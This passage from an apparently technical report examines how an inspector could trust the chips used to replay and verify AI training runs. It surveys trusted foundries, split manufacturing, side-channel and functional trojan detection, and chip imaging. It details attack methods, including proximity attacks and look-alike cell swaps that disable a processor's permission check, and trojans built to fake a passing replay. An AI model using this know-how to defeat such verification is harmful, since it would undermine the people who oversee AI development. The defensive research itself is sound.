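| Early 2007 | 90 nm (Cohen) | 65 nm |
| Fiscal 2009 | 65 and 45 nm (Office of the Secretary of Defense) | 45 nm |
| 2017 | 32 nm at GlobalFoundries, 90 nm elsewhere (NDIA) | 16/14 nm widely available, with 10 nm arriving |

Shavit put the largest process node for efficient training chips at about 14 nanometres. By that measure, no accredited US foundry could have made a competitive AI accelerator in 2017.

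Relying on slower chips from an older process would be expensive for the inspector but probably would not rule out replay. Sandia National Laboratories (2011) argued that military systems do not always need the newest process to outperform an opponent's, and an inspector needs less computing power than the developer because replay repeats only a sample of the run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 accelerators for 100 days, and the inspector replays 0.1% of the steps. That takes 1,000 accelerator-days. If the inspector's chips are ten times slower, 100 of them could do the work in 100 days. They would need enough memory for the model, and software that adds up the partial results in the original order.

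### Research programs to reduce the dependence

Well before the sale, US agencies had started looking for ways to use fabs they did not control. Most of the work came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder.

DARPA began its TRUST program in 2006 and 2007 to find out whether a chip from an untrusted source did what its design specified and nothing else. It paid one group to supply test chips and others to develop ways of finding changes in them. Defense Industry Daily reported a $13 million contract with the University of Southern California for the test chips, due for completion in February 2012, but gave no detection rates. The clearest public sign of what the work achieved is Hamilton's testimony three years later that government laboratories could analyse chips in depth, but only on a limited basis.

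TRUST was meant for examiners who could compare a chip with its original design, which buyers of commercial chips usually don't have. In its next program, IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits), DARPA looked for ways to work out a chip's function with only a partial specification and without destroying the chip. An inspector with a finished Ascend accelerator would be in nearly the same position. In 2014 DARPA announced that one product of IRIS, a laser-scanning microscope from the research institute SRI International, had gone to the Navy's laboratory at Crane, Indiana, where Hamilton worked. The microscope was useful, but it gave examiners no routine way to certify a large processor.

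DARPA launched SHIELD in 2014 to detect counterfeit chips. Every chip's package would contain a separate "dielet", about a tenth of a millimetre on each side and costing less than a cent. A reader would power the dielet and send it a random number, which the dielet would encrypt with a secret key to prove its identity. Sensors would record attempts to remove or tamper with it. A buyer could then tell a new part from a recycled or relabelled one. SHIELD would not have exposed a foundry trojan, because a chip with altered circuitry would leave the factory with a genuine dielet. The dielets did not become a standard part of commercial chips.

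### Split manufacturing

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took another approach in its Trusted Integrated Chips program, launched in 2011. IARPA wanted to use an advanced foreign foundry without letting the foundry learn what it was making.

A foundry makes a chip's transistors first, then adds many layers of metal wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, which need the most advanced machines. A trusted fab then adds the upper wiring, which is coarser. The untrusted foundry sees many gates but not all of the connections between them.

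The method works physically. In 2014, Vaidyanathan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported measurements from 130-nanometre test chips whose production was split after the first metal layer. They found little loss of speed or increase in area compared with making the whole chip in one place. Because the 130-nanometre process was already old by then, the result is only a proof of principle for modern accelerators.

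The method's security depends on how hard it is to guess the missing wires. If the designer cuts ten wires, the first foundry has to match ten outputs to ten inputs, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them. With 100 cut wires there are about 9 × 10^157 ways, far too many to try.

The foundry does not have to try them all, because layout software places connected gates close together to keep wires short. An attacker can therefore start by joining each loose end to its nearest plausible partner. In *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed that this "proximity attack" recovered 96% of the missing connections on average in a set of small test circuits. Later attacks also used the facts that a loose end often points towards its partner, that a gate can drive only a limited number of others, and that designers avoid connections that send a signal round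 in a loop.

If an attacker guesses 96% of 1,000 hidden wires correctly, 40 are still wrong, and a copy of the chip would probably fail. Inserting a trojan requires far fewer correct guesses. If the trojan depends on three of those wires and each guess has an independent 96% chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.96³, or about 88%.

Designers can make the guesses harder by moving gates away from the ones they connect to, or by sending more of the wiring to the trusted fab. Imeson and colleagues proposed a measurable goal in 2013, which is to make every sensitive gate look the same to the first foundry as at least k − 1 others. With k = 50, an attacker who picks one candidate has a 2% chance of hitting the right gate. Attacking all 50 would take a larger trojan, which tests are more likely to catch. These defenses require longer wires, which make the chip slower and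 larger.

Choosing where to split the chip requires a similar compromise. A split just above the transistors hides most of the wiring, but the trusted fab must then align very fine features with another company's wafer. A split higher up is easier to manufacture but hides less. In a 2023 doctoral thesis from Tallinn, *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits*, Perez judged that split manufacturing was not yet practical for large-scale production.

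Split manufacturing might help a US company that has its own accelerator made abroad. Without all the wiring, the foundry would find it harder to locate the sensitive registers, a task the attackers in the 7-nanometre contest did not face. But the method assumes that the foundry doesn't have the full design, and SMIC could get the Ascend design from Huawei.

### From accredited sites to measured assurance

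By 2017 the Pentagon's advisers no longer thought accreditation was enough. A second task force of the Defense Science Board, on cyber threats to the supply chain, found that the Defense Department could not afford to maintain its own trusted foundry. The task force recommended using commercial foundries under a strategy that did not rely exclusively on trust. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the Pentagon hoped to develop technologies that would make any foundry a trusted source, and to have access to several advanced fabs by 2019.

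Under the existing instruction, a custom chip for a critical military system had to come from an accredited supplier. The NDIA working group instead proposed three levels of trust, which would depend on how much damage a compromised chip could do and how severe the threat was where the military used it. A contractor would submit a plan showing how its design and manufacturing methods reached the required level. The group still wanted an accredited foundry if the circuit itself was secret.

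The Pentagon came to call this approach "quantifiable assurance". Evidence about the chip and its production partly replaces clearances. A customer can hash the layout file at each handover, keep signed logs of who edited it, compare the file the foundry returns with the one it received, and examine a sample of finished chips. Hamilton had already urged the department to "acquire to verify", meaning that contracts should require suppliers to deliver the design files, which make later checks much cheaper.

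Accreditation is still in use. The contract notice in AFCEA's *Department of Defense Contracts Semiconductors* describes IBM's task, worth up to $576 million, as an "evidence-based" trusted enclave in a commercial manufacturing environment. The Pentagon is therefore paying for both controlled premises and evidence about what happens inside them.

The change matters for inspections between states. A rival has no reason to accept a security clearance, which is one government's judgment of its own people, but it could in principle check a hash, a signed log or an image of a circuit. This evidence is only as reliable as the methods for finding trojans, though, and the Pentagon collects it for its own use.

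### Secure Enclave and advanced US fabrication

The largest recent attempt to close the technology gap is the Secure Enclave program, which pays for protected production of advanced chips for the US military and intelligence agencies. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for the program under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories. The award was many times the yearly cost of the old IBM contract.

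In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, with $3.2 billion coming from the Secure Enclave award and the rest from other grants that Intel had not yet received. Intel said it would still meet its obligations under the Secure Enclave program. The public announcements included few details about which chips Intel would make for the program or how many.

Intel's 18A process, its most advanced, went into volume production in Arizona in 2025, and the first laptops with 18A processors went on sale in January 2026. This followed a recovery plan with $100 billion of investment through 2027, according to American Affairs, a policy journal. The United States now has a domestically owned company with a process good enough for AI accelerators, which the Trusted Foundry Program lacked in 2017. Someone still has to design an accelerator for that process and make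 it on a production line that the government has vetted.

TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. In October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first US-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. But the factory belongs to a Taiwanese company, and Blackwell wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The memory stacks came mostly from South Korea. By Cohen's standard, the accelerator did not stay in vetted hands throughout production.

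China has the same problem at a different stage of the supply chain. A Chinese inspector could use Ascend accelerators made by SMIC, and would then control both the designer and the foundry. But SMIC relies on foreign manufacturing equipment, and US companies have long dominated chip design software.

### Using a trusted chip for replay

If these gaps close and a US inspector has accelerators that vetted US companies designed, manufactured, packaged and delivered, the inspector no longer has to fear that the inspected state rigged them to pass a check that should fail. This is close to a full solution when the inspector can use the same type of accelerator as the developer. For example, if a Chinese developer trained its model on Nvidia accelerators, the inspector can replay the training steps on the same type from its own supply, and the arithmetic can match very closely.

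Choosing chips by their origin reassures only one side at a time, and the inspected party will see the same cluster differently. For years the NSA managed the contract for the trusted production line, which would give a Chinese developer reason for suspicion. Guarding the room protects the developer against leaks but not against a false alarm, because the developer cannot tell whether a reported mismatch comes from rounding, a fault or a deliberate change to the chip. China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 shows how readily such suspicion can arise without technical evidence.

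A run on Ascend accelerators brings back the rounding mismatch. In principle, a US foundry could avoid it by manufacturing Huawei's own design, and the copy could give identical results even with transistors of a different size. But Huawei would have to hand over its design code, which is among its most valuable secrets, and engineers would have to lay out the whole chip again for the new process. The inspector also still couldn't trust the chip, because the trusted foundry would reproduce any trojan in Huawei's design.

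An inspector could instead ask a US designer for an accelerator that can follow Huawei's order of operations. The inspected party would have to supply exact documentation of the Ascend's arithmetic, but the inspector could test it by comparing both chips' results on numbers the inspector chose. The hardware would still come from vetted suppliers. The designer would have to plan for this before the chip went to the foundry, and would probably have to repeat the work for each new generation of Ascend. Without such a chip, an inspector that insists on using fabs it controls has to accept a wider tolerance and the greater risk of forgery that comes with it.

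## The second answer: testing finished chips electrically

If an inspector could confirm that a finished chip did exactly what its design specified, it would not matter which fab made the chip. The inspector could then use Ascend accelerators to replay a Chinese training run and compare the results closely, without the rounding mismatch that comes with chips from its own fabs.

Electrical tests leave the chip usable, so the inspector can test every accelerator in the replay cluster, whereas imaging the circuitry usually destroys the chip. The inspector can either compare the chip's outputs with correct answers or measure physical effects of the computation, such as power consumption.

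### Checking the outputs

In functional testing, the tester gives the chip inputs and checks its outputs. Correct answers are easy to obtain for an accelerator, because any other computer can multiply the same matrices and get the same result apart from rounding. It is harder to get a chip with a trojan to produce a wrong answer during the test.

The trigger in the earlier example needs one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tries a billion random numbers every second covers only about 0.17% of the possibilities in a year. Using more chips helps if they all contain the same trojan. With 10,000 accelerators, each trying different numbers, the tester would try every possible number in about three weeks. But an attacker could require two particular 64-bit numbers in a row, which would take a somewhat larger trigger. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such pairs, and the 10,000 accelerators would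 cover about one part in 10^18 of them in a year. The attacker would still have to get the two numbers into the chip, but in a replay the inspected party supplies the data.

These figures understate the tester's difficulty, because the tester normally doesn't know which wires the trigger is connected to and can't set them directly. Factory tests, which are designed to find defects, don't solve the problem either.

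A tester who has the gate-level design can do better than random guessing. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, use a scoring method called SCOAP, which estimates how hard it is to force each wire to 0 or to 1. A wire that comes straight from outside the chip scores 1 for either value. For an AND gate, the score for a 1 is the sum of its inputs' scores plus one, because every input has to be 1. The score for a 0 is the lowest input score plus one, because a single 0 is enough. An AND gate with 64 outside inputs therefore scores 65 for a 1 and 2 for a 0. The tester can use software to force each high-scoring wire to its rare value many times, in the hope of also meeting the trojan's full condition.

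### Provoking rare events without the design

A buyer of off-the-shelf processors has no gate-level design to score. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) proposed learning from a different processor whose design is public. Processors with the same instruction set (the basic commands that programs can give them) must handle many of the same unusual situations, such as a request for data at a misaligned memory address. A program that causes such a situation in one processor will often cause it in another.

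Hasan and colleagues ran ordinary benchmark programs on a simulation of a public processor, mor1kx Cappuccino, and recorded how often each internal signal changed. For a single wire, they defined rarity as the share of time it spent at its less common value. A script traced each rare signal back to the instructions that affect it, and a language model wrote a short program to cause the rare event. If the program failed, the model received the reason and tried again.

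They then ran the programs on simulations of two other open-source processors, which stood in for bought chips. In Marocchino, which has the same instruction set as the first processor, the programs set off 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%), those with a rarity of 5% or less. In PicoRV32, which has a similar but not identical instruction set, they set off 86 of 101 (85%). The programs were also tested in Marocchino on a set of more complex triggers made from sequences of events, and set off between about 60% and nearly 100% of them, depending on the part of the processor. The least likely of these triggers had an estimated probability of 4.6 × 10^−16 per clock cycle, so a processor running ordinary programs at a billion cycles per second would produce it about once in 25 days.

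These percentages count the triggers that were set off, not the trojans that were detected. Hasan and colleagues could see each trigger fire inside the simulation, but someone testing a real chip would notice only if the payload changed an output or another measurable quantity. They also left out signals in the first processor that never changed during the benchmarks, which an attacker would have good reason to choose. Applying the method to an accelerator would require a public design with a similar instruction set, and neither Huawei nor Nvidia publishes one for its data-center accelerators.

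### Measuring power, delay and radio emission

A trojan can have physical effects before its trigger occurs. Gates draw current and emit a weak electromagnetic signal when they switch, and they leak a little current even when idle. An extra gate attached to a wire slightly slows the signal on that wire. Engineers call these effects side channels because they reveal something about a circuit's activity without going through its normal outputs.

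*Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) turned side channels into a test for trojans. The tester runs the same inputs through a few chips from a batch, records each chip's power consumption over time, and then takes those chips apart to confirm that they match the design. Their recordings form a "fingerprint" that describes the average clean chip and how much clean chips normally differ. The tester then measures the rest of the batch in the same way and rejects any chip that falls outside the normal range. To make small trojans stand out, the analysis concentrates on features of the recordings that hardly vary between clean chips.

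In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They warned that finding still smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design chips differently. Kutzner and colleagues later tried the fingerprint method on a small encryption circuit with a working trojan and found that noise and normal variation could hide the trojan in real measurements.

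The variation arises because no two transistors come out exactly alike. Suppose clean chips draw 100 watts on average during a test, with a standard deviation of 5 watts from chip to chip. A trojan with 0.1% of the chip's gates, switching as often as the rest, adds 0.1 watts, which is one-fiftieth of the standard deviation. Repeating the measurement on one chip reduces the instrument's noise but leaves the differences between chips. If the tester compares the average of n clean chips with the average of n suspect ones, and wants the 0.1-watt gap to be three times the standard error, the number needed is

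$n = 2 \times \left( \dfrac{3 \times 5}{0.1} \right)^2 = 45{,}000$

The tester would need 45,000 chips of each kind. Fingerprinting does better because it uses the shape of the power curve as well as the total, but it has to overcome the same variation.

### The golden-chip problem

All these comparisons require a golden chip, a reference chip known to be free of trojans. If only a few chips in a batch have a trojan, the tester can look for chips that differ from the rest. But if the foundry put the trojan in the masks, every chip has it, and the fingerprint of a "normal" chip includes the trojan.

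Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the reference chips apart, which requires reliable imaging and the original design. A tester could instead calculate what a clean chip's measurements should be. *LASCA* (2020) uses a neural network to relate the signal delays predicted at the design stage to those measured in the finished chip, and found close to 90% of trojans in simulation. It needs no reference chip, but it needs the designer's timing data.

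A tester can also use the chip as its own reference by comparing the current drawn by neighbouring regions, which manufacturing variation tends to affect in similar ways. This looks promising for accelerators because they contain many copies of the same processing block, and a trojan in one copy might stand out against the others. However, an attacker who changed the block's design, or altered every copy on the masks, would evade this test because the copies would still match.

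The tester can also compare a chip with itself at two different times, as in *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity*, so variation between chips doesn't affect the result. A clean circuit that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs should draw the same current each time. If a trojan contains a counter that has advanced between the two tests, the current will differ slightly. The published evidence comes from simulations of three designs and three trojans, and from measurements on several customer-configurable chips. But a trigger that only compares an input with a fixed number has no memory, so it would draw the same current both times.

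### Electromagnetic detection without a reference

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a test that looks for two patterns of behaviour in a single chip. The tester runs many inputs and records the chip's electromagnetic emission each time. Software turns each recording into a picture of its frequencies over time. An image-recognition network extracts the picture's main features, and further processing reduces them to one number. The numbers from all the recordings should form one cluster if the chip is clean and two if a trojan was active for part of the test.

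The test circuit performed AES-128 encryption, a widely used standard. It ran on an FPGA, a customer-configurable chip like the ProASIC3. Tahghigh and Salmani placed the probe over the part of the chip with the strongest emissions and ran 1,000 inputs through each version of the circuit. The recordings from the clean version formed one cluster. Each of the four trojans produced a second cluster. These second clusters held about 50%, 40%, 21% and 35% of the recordings from their respective versions.

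The method flagged all four trojans, but Tahghigh and Salmani knew the triggers and set them off often. The first trojan switched on halfway through the test and stayed on. According to the published schedule, the third was active in only about 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, so roughly half of the recordings in its cluster must have come from encryptions during which it was inactive. The decision rule treats a chip as suspect only if at least 20% of its recordings look unusual, but Tahghigh and Salmani expect a triggered trojan to show up in perhaps 2–5%. At that rate the chip would pass, as would a chip whose trojan stayed dormant throughout the test.

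Encryption is an easy case for this method because the circuit repeats nearly the same operations for every input. An accelerator switches between multiplying matrices, moving data and waiting for other chips, so its emissions would form several clusters even without a trojan.

### Power signatures of dormant trojans

Two papers from July 2026 look for trojans before they activate. Both use a public collection of power recordings from FPGAs with known trojans. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) trains a neural network on recordings of clean circuits to predict each power reading from the previous 50. Large prediction errors suggest that the circuit contains a trojan.

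To find the smallest effect the network could detect, they added random noise to clean recordings as a substitute for a dormant trojan. With noise at 1% of peak power, accuracy was 55.7%, little better than guessing. It rose to 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. They concluded that a trojan with an effect below 3% might escape detection. They also acknowledge that real trojans may behave differently from random noise.

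*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) examines how strongly power consumption varies at each frequency. Some trojans contain a counter or code generator that runs continuously, even while the payload is off, and this adds regular ripples to the power consumption. Accuracy averaged 89.6% across eight dormant trojans, ranging from 77.3% for one that only altered the leakage current to 100% for one with a running code generator.

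However, Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate detector for each trojan, using labelled recordings with and without that trojan. An inspector looking for an unknown trojan would have no such recordings. The data also contain little or none of the variation that makes golden-chip comparisons difficult. *PATCH-FFT* describes a single FPGA per trojan, while the companion paper says the recordings came from two boards. Senevirathne and Rezaei imitated variation by adding noise, and accuracy fell to 80.4% at the highest noise level. A laboratory could take thousands of recordings from each chip and classify the chip by the majority result, but this would not correct for a clean chip whose recordings were consistently unusual.

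### Monitoring the chip in use

A runtime monitor checks a chip while it works, so it may catch a trojan when the real trigger arrives. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) adds a small checker between a processor and the memory that holds its program. During installation, the checker calculates a few check bits from each instruction and its address and stores them. Each time the processor fetches an instruction, the checker repeats the calculation and raises an alarm if the bits differ.

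The researchers built the checker for a small open-source processor, RI5CY, on an FPGA. It added less than 1% more logic and did not slow the processor down. They imitated trojans by redirecting or changing the instructions the processor fetched, with 10,000 random activations for each test. In the paper's results, the final version missed an average of 0.166% of the activations that changed an instruction, or about 17 in 10,000, although the paper claims that the checker detected every activation. The checker raised no false alarms.

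The result provides little evidence about a replay, because the checker monitors only which instructions the processor fetches. A trojan that causes a false pass could leave every instruction unchanged and alter the result of a multiplication. Palumbo and Salvador also trust the foundry and assume that the trojan came from the supplier of a design block, but an inspector testing an Ascend accelerator would have to suspect the foundry too.

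### Machine-learning detectors on larger designs

Some detectors search the design itself. They treat a gate-level design as a graph, with wires as points and gates as the links between them, and learn which patterns suggest a trojan. Researchers usually train and test them on public circuits with a few thousand gates, or tens of thousands at most. Popryho and colleagues wanted to know how well the detectors would work on larger designs.

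The researchers built a benchmark from seven designs, ranging from 30,000 to 1.78 million nodes. For each design, software used SCOAP scores to find wires that rarely change or are hard to observe, then inserted a trigger and a payload there, using basic patterns that a language model had written in advance. Each altered design had to behave exactly like the original while the trigger was off and pass the standard checks on timing and test circuitry.

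| Detector | Result on the larger designs |
| --- | --- |
| HW2VEC | Lost most of its sensitivity from the second design onwards, and failed to process the four largest |
| Netwise | Processed every design, but became less sensitive on the four largest |
| NetVGE | Still highlighted parts of the affected logic, with an accuracy of 49–70% |

None of the three reliably located the exact trigger. Partin-Vaisband had helped develop both Netwise and NetVGE, so the benchmark was not designed to make rival tools look bad. The detectors struggled partly because Popryho and colleagues trained them on small public circuits. Larger training examples might help, but the researchers argue that more data would not be enough. A detector has to connect a trigger with a payload that may be many gates away, and dividing a large design into pieces that fit in memory often cuts that connection.

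These tools also need the gate-level design, which an inspector with only a finished chip does not have. They would become relevant if the inspected party handed over the design or someone reconstructed it from images of the chip.

### From test circuits to accelerators

The circuits in these experiments are tiny compared with an accelerator. Researchers measure FPGA circuits in lookup tables, each equivalent to several gates, so the sizes below are only roughly comparable.

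| Circuit | Size |
| --- | --- |
| AES encryption circuit in the public power recordings | 9,707 lookup tables |
| RI5CY processor used by Palumbo and Salvador | 15,314 lookup tables |
| Largest design in the benchmark by Popryho and colleagues | 1.78 million nodes |
| Modern production chips, according to Popryho and colleagues | Tens to hundreds of millions of standard cells, and tens of billions of transistors |
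| Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, according to Nvidia | 208 billion transistors |

Even if each node in the largest benchmark design stood for ten transistors, Blackwell would have more than 10,000 times as many transistors. The trojans are also large relative to the circuits around them. Those in the power recordings take up 0.29% to 4.46% of the original circuit's area, according to Senevirathne and colleagues. A trojan with 0.29% of Blackwell's transistors would have about 600 million, while the kill switch described at the 2015 congressional hearing needed only 1,000.

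This difference affects power measurements most. In an accelerator that draws about 1,000 watts, the 3% detection limit corresponds to 30 watts. If every transistor used equal power, 1,000 transistors out of 208 billion would draw about five millionths of a watt. Holding a probe over a small area would improve the odds of detection by excluding most of the chip, but the tester would first have to guess where to look. The detection rates from small encryption circuits therefore give no reason to expect similar rates on an accelerator.

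Other findings should carry over better. Functional tests will catch a payload that activates often, whatever the size of the chip, and electrical measurements may reveal a trojan that is large or constantly active. If only some accelerators in a batch contain added circuitry, comparing many of them could expose the difference, provided the change is large enough. To avoid this, an attacker would have to put the trojan in every chip, including those sold to customers who might examine them more closely. COVERT's method of provoking rare events could also work on larger processors, because it relies on knowledge of what the processor does rather than on a faint physical signal. It would still need a similar public design and some way of noticing the payload.

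Most of the stronger methods depend on information from the designer, such as the gate-level design, the expected delays or the layout needed to confirm a golden chip. For an Ascend accelerator, Huawei and SMIC hold that information. Without it, an inspector can compare Ascend chips with one another and check their arithmetic, but cannot establish what circuitry the chips are supposed to contain.

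## The second answer: imaging the circuitry

Images of the circuitry can reveal an extra gate or a swapped cell even if the trojan's trigger never occurs, while electrical tests can detect a trojan only if it has some measurable effect. But the sharpest images come from methods that destroy the chip, and imaging a large chip takes a very long time.

### Photographing a chip from behind

To see the standard cells from above, an examiner has to strip off the metal wiring that covers them, layer by layer. Removing the silicon from the back of the chip is quicker and exposes all the cells at once.

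Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), imaged the circuitry. They milled away most of the silicon and etched off more with choline hydroxide. They then photographed the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and records how strongly each point scatters them. Each image covers only a small area, so software had to stitch thousands together.

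The software then lined up the stitched image with the layout file. It flipped the image, because the microscope had viewed the chip from behind, and corrected a slight distortion left by the stitching. The layout file gives the position and type of every cell, so the software could cut the image into cells and label each one.

Cells with the same label should look the same, so the software used one cell of each type as a template and flagged any others that differed. It also checked the places where the layout had only filler cells. A working cell contains vias, small vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots, so a group of dots in a filler cell suggests that someone has added logic.

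The chip cannot work afterwards because its transistors need the silicon that the examiner removed. The comparison also covers only the cells, so if an attacker rerouted wires in the upper metal layers, the examiner would have to photograph and remove those layers one at a time to find the change.

### The 2023 test on four chips

Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A "red team" altered the chips' layout files, and a "blue team" looked for the changes. All About Circuits explained that the red team used the files because it could not alter chips that already existed. The software has to find the same kind of mismatch whether the chip or the file was altered. Each file had ten changes, equivalent to four added cells and six replaced ones.

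| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Microscope time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
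| Unchanged cells flagged | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Even on the 28-nanometre chip, the software wrongly flagged about one cell in 4,000, few enough for a person to check by eye. Debris or dust caused 161 of the wrong flags across the four chips.

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably improve the software enough to catch them. But the 2023 results did not show whether the software missed them because the images were too poor or because the cells looked too similar. If the cells looked too similar, a better microscope might not help.

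### Measuring how alike two cells look

The team published its images and layout files, and three of its members used them again in March 2026 with new colleagues. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how similar the cells were while keeping the influence of image quality as small as possible.

They first reduced the picture of each cell to dots marking the positions of its vias. For the noisy 28-nanometre images, they used a method that treats brightness as height and keeps only the peaks that stand out from their surroundings. They then took 50 random examples of each type of cell, shifted them until the dots lined up, and kept only the dots that appeared in most of the examples. This removed specks of dust, which rarely appear in the same place twice, and left one clean pattern of dots for each type.

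To compare two types, the software lays one pattern over the other in the position where most vias match. Two vias match if they are less than half the process's minimum feature spacing apart. The similarity score is

$s = \dfrac{\text{matched positions}}{\text{matched positions} + \text{unmatched vias}}$

For example, two versions of an OR gate had 12 matches and 4 unmatched vias, so their score was 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same.

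Dorschel and colleagues then scored every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. A cell of another width would not fit into the gap, and swapping two cells that do the same job would not change the chip's logic.

| Cell library | Average score | Pairs scoring 1 | Most similar cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 (highest 0.97) | XOR and XNOR |
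| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Tie-high and tie-low |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Inverter and buffer (four pairs), XOR and XNOR (one pair) |

In each of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are the same. An inverter flips a signal, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. A tie-high cell always outputs 1, and a tie-low cell always outputs 0. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions".

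The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the cells themselves, and that reducing noise would not distinguish two cell types with the same via pattern. They also expect the problem to get worse in smaller processes, where tighter layouts may force cells into more regular patterns. That would affect AI accelerators, which need processes much smaller than 28 nanometres. But the study covered only one library for each process, and the large change appeared only in the last of the four processes, so the trend is still a guess.

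### Random swaps and chosen swaps

The new measure also improved the software for finding trojans. The 2026 version flags a cell if another type in the library fits its picture clearly better than the type named in the layout file. It found all 24 cells that the red team had replaced, including the three that the earlier software had missed.

| Unchanged cells flagged in the search for replacements | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
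| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 software | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| 2026 software | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues report that the number of false positives fell for three of the four chips, but their figures show a fall for only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, the new software misidentified bright specks in the images as vias. They recommend using the two methods together because the methods fail for different reasons.

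The red team had picked its replacements at random, but a competent attacker would choose cells that look like the originals. To simulate such an attack, Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs in each library and compared every example of one cell with the pattern for the other. At 28 nanometres, the software missed very many of the swaps within the five identical-looking pairs but did much better on the other five. At 65 nanometres, it missed about half of the swaps for two pairs and about a fifth or fewer for the other eight.

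### A backdoor made from two cells

Dorschel and colleagues then used such swaps to build a trojan in Ibex, a small processor core that uses the public RISC-V instruction set. Before Ibex carries out certain instructions, it checks whether the program has permission. Two swaps between inverters and buffers in a 28-nanometre layout, or three between XNOR and XOR gates in a 65-nanometre layout, made this check always pass. Any program could then read encryption keys or other protected data. The swaps needed no new wiring because the replacement cells connect at the same points as the originals.

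Nobody manufactured or photographed the altered processors. The researchers used the same cell libraries as the 2023 chips, so they could judge from existing images how nearly all of the swapped cells would look. They describe the trojan as undetectable in images of this quality. The evidence for this is weaker at 65 nanometres than at 28, because at 65 no two cells with different functions had identical patterns.

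The trojan also has no trigger, so it is always active, and a test program that tried a forbidden operation would expose it immediately. Dorschel and colleagues say that a triggered version would need significantly more swaps. The gap that Trippel and colleagues noted therefore remains. Nobody has yet shown a trojan made only from swapped cells that is both stealthy and controllable, and an attacker who wanted a false pass would need that control.

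### Leaving look-alike cells out of the design

The proposed remedy is for the designer to find the pairs of cells that look the same and tell the layout software not to use them. In the 28-nanometre library, the five pairs contain nine types of cell, each in eight variants, so this takes 72 instructions. When Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex again without these cells, area grew by 0.013%, timing worsened by 0.047% and power rose by 0.022%. The foundry could still insert an excluded cell, but the layout would no longer contain an identical-looking cell for it to replace. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to design future libraries so that no two types of cell share a via pattern.

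Better imaging might separate some pairs without changing the design. Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front could distinguish an inverter from a NOR gate in the 40-nanometre library, but would show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nanometres.

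The study assumes an honest designer and an attacker who only swaps standard cells. An attacker who changed the doping instead would not be limited to pairs of cells that look alike. The remedy also has to be in place before manufacture, so an inspector who buys finished Ascend accelerators would have to trust that Huawei used it and that Huawei's layout file contains no trojans.

### X-ray methods

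X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can show buried circuitry without removing the layers above it. As in a hospital CT scan, X-ray images taken from many angles can be combined into a three-dimensional image. Imaging a chip requires far finer detail than a hospital scan, and ordinary X-ray optics cannot provide it.

Ptychography avoids the limits of the optics. An X-ray beam lights up a small spot on the chip, and a detector records the pattern of scattered rays. The beam then moves to a spot that overlaps the first, and so on across the sample. A computer works out what structure would produce all the recorded patterns. The technique needs a very bright and uniform beam, which usually comes from a synchrotron, a building-sized ring of fast-moving electrons.

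*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes an early success, in which a chip made with 22-nanometre technology was imaged at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres. The record is now 4 nanometres, according to *New X-ray world record*, which Senn (2024) wrote for the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The image showed individual transistors in a sample from a commercial 7-nanometre chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, though a brighter beam could in theory cut this to one hour.

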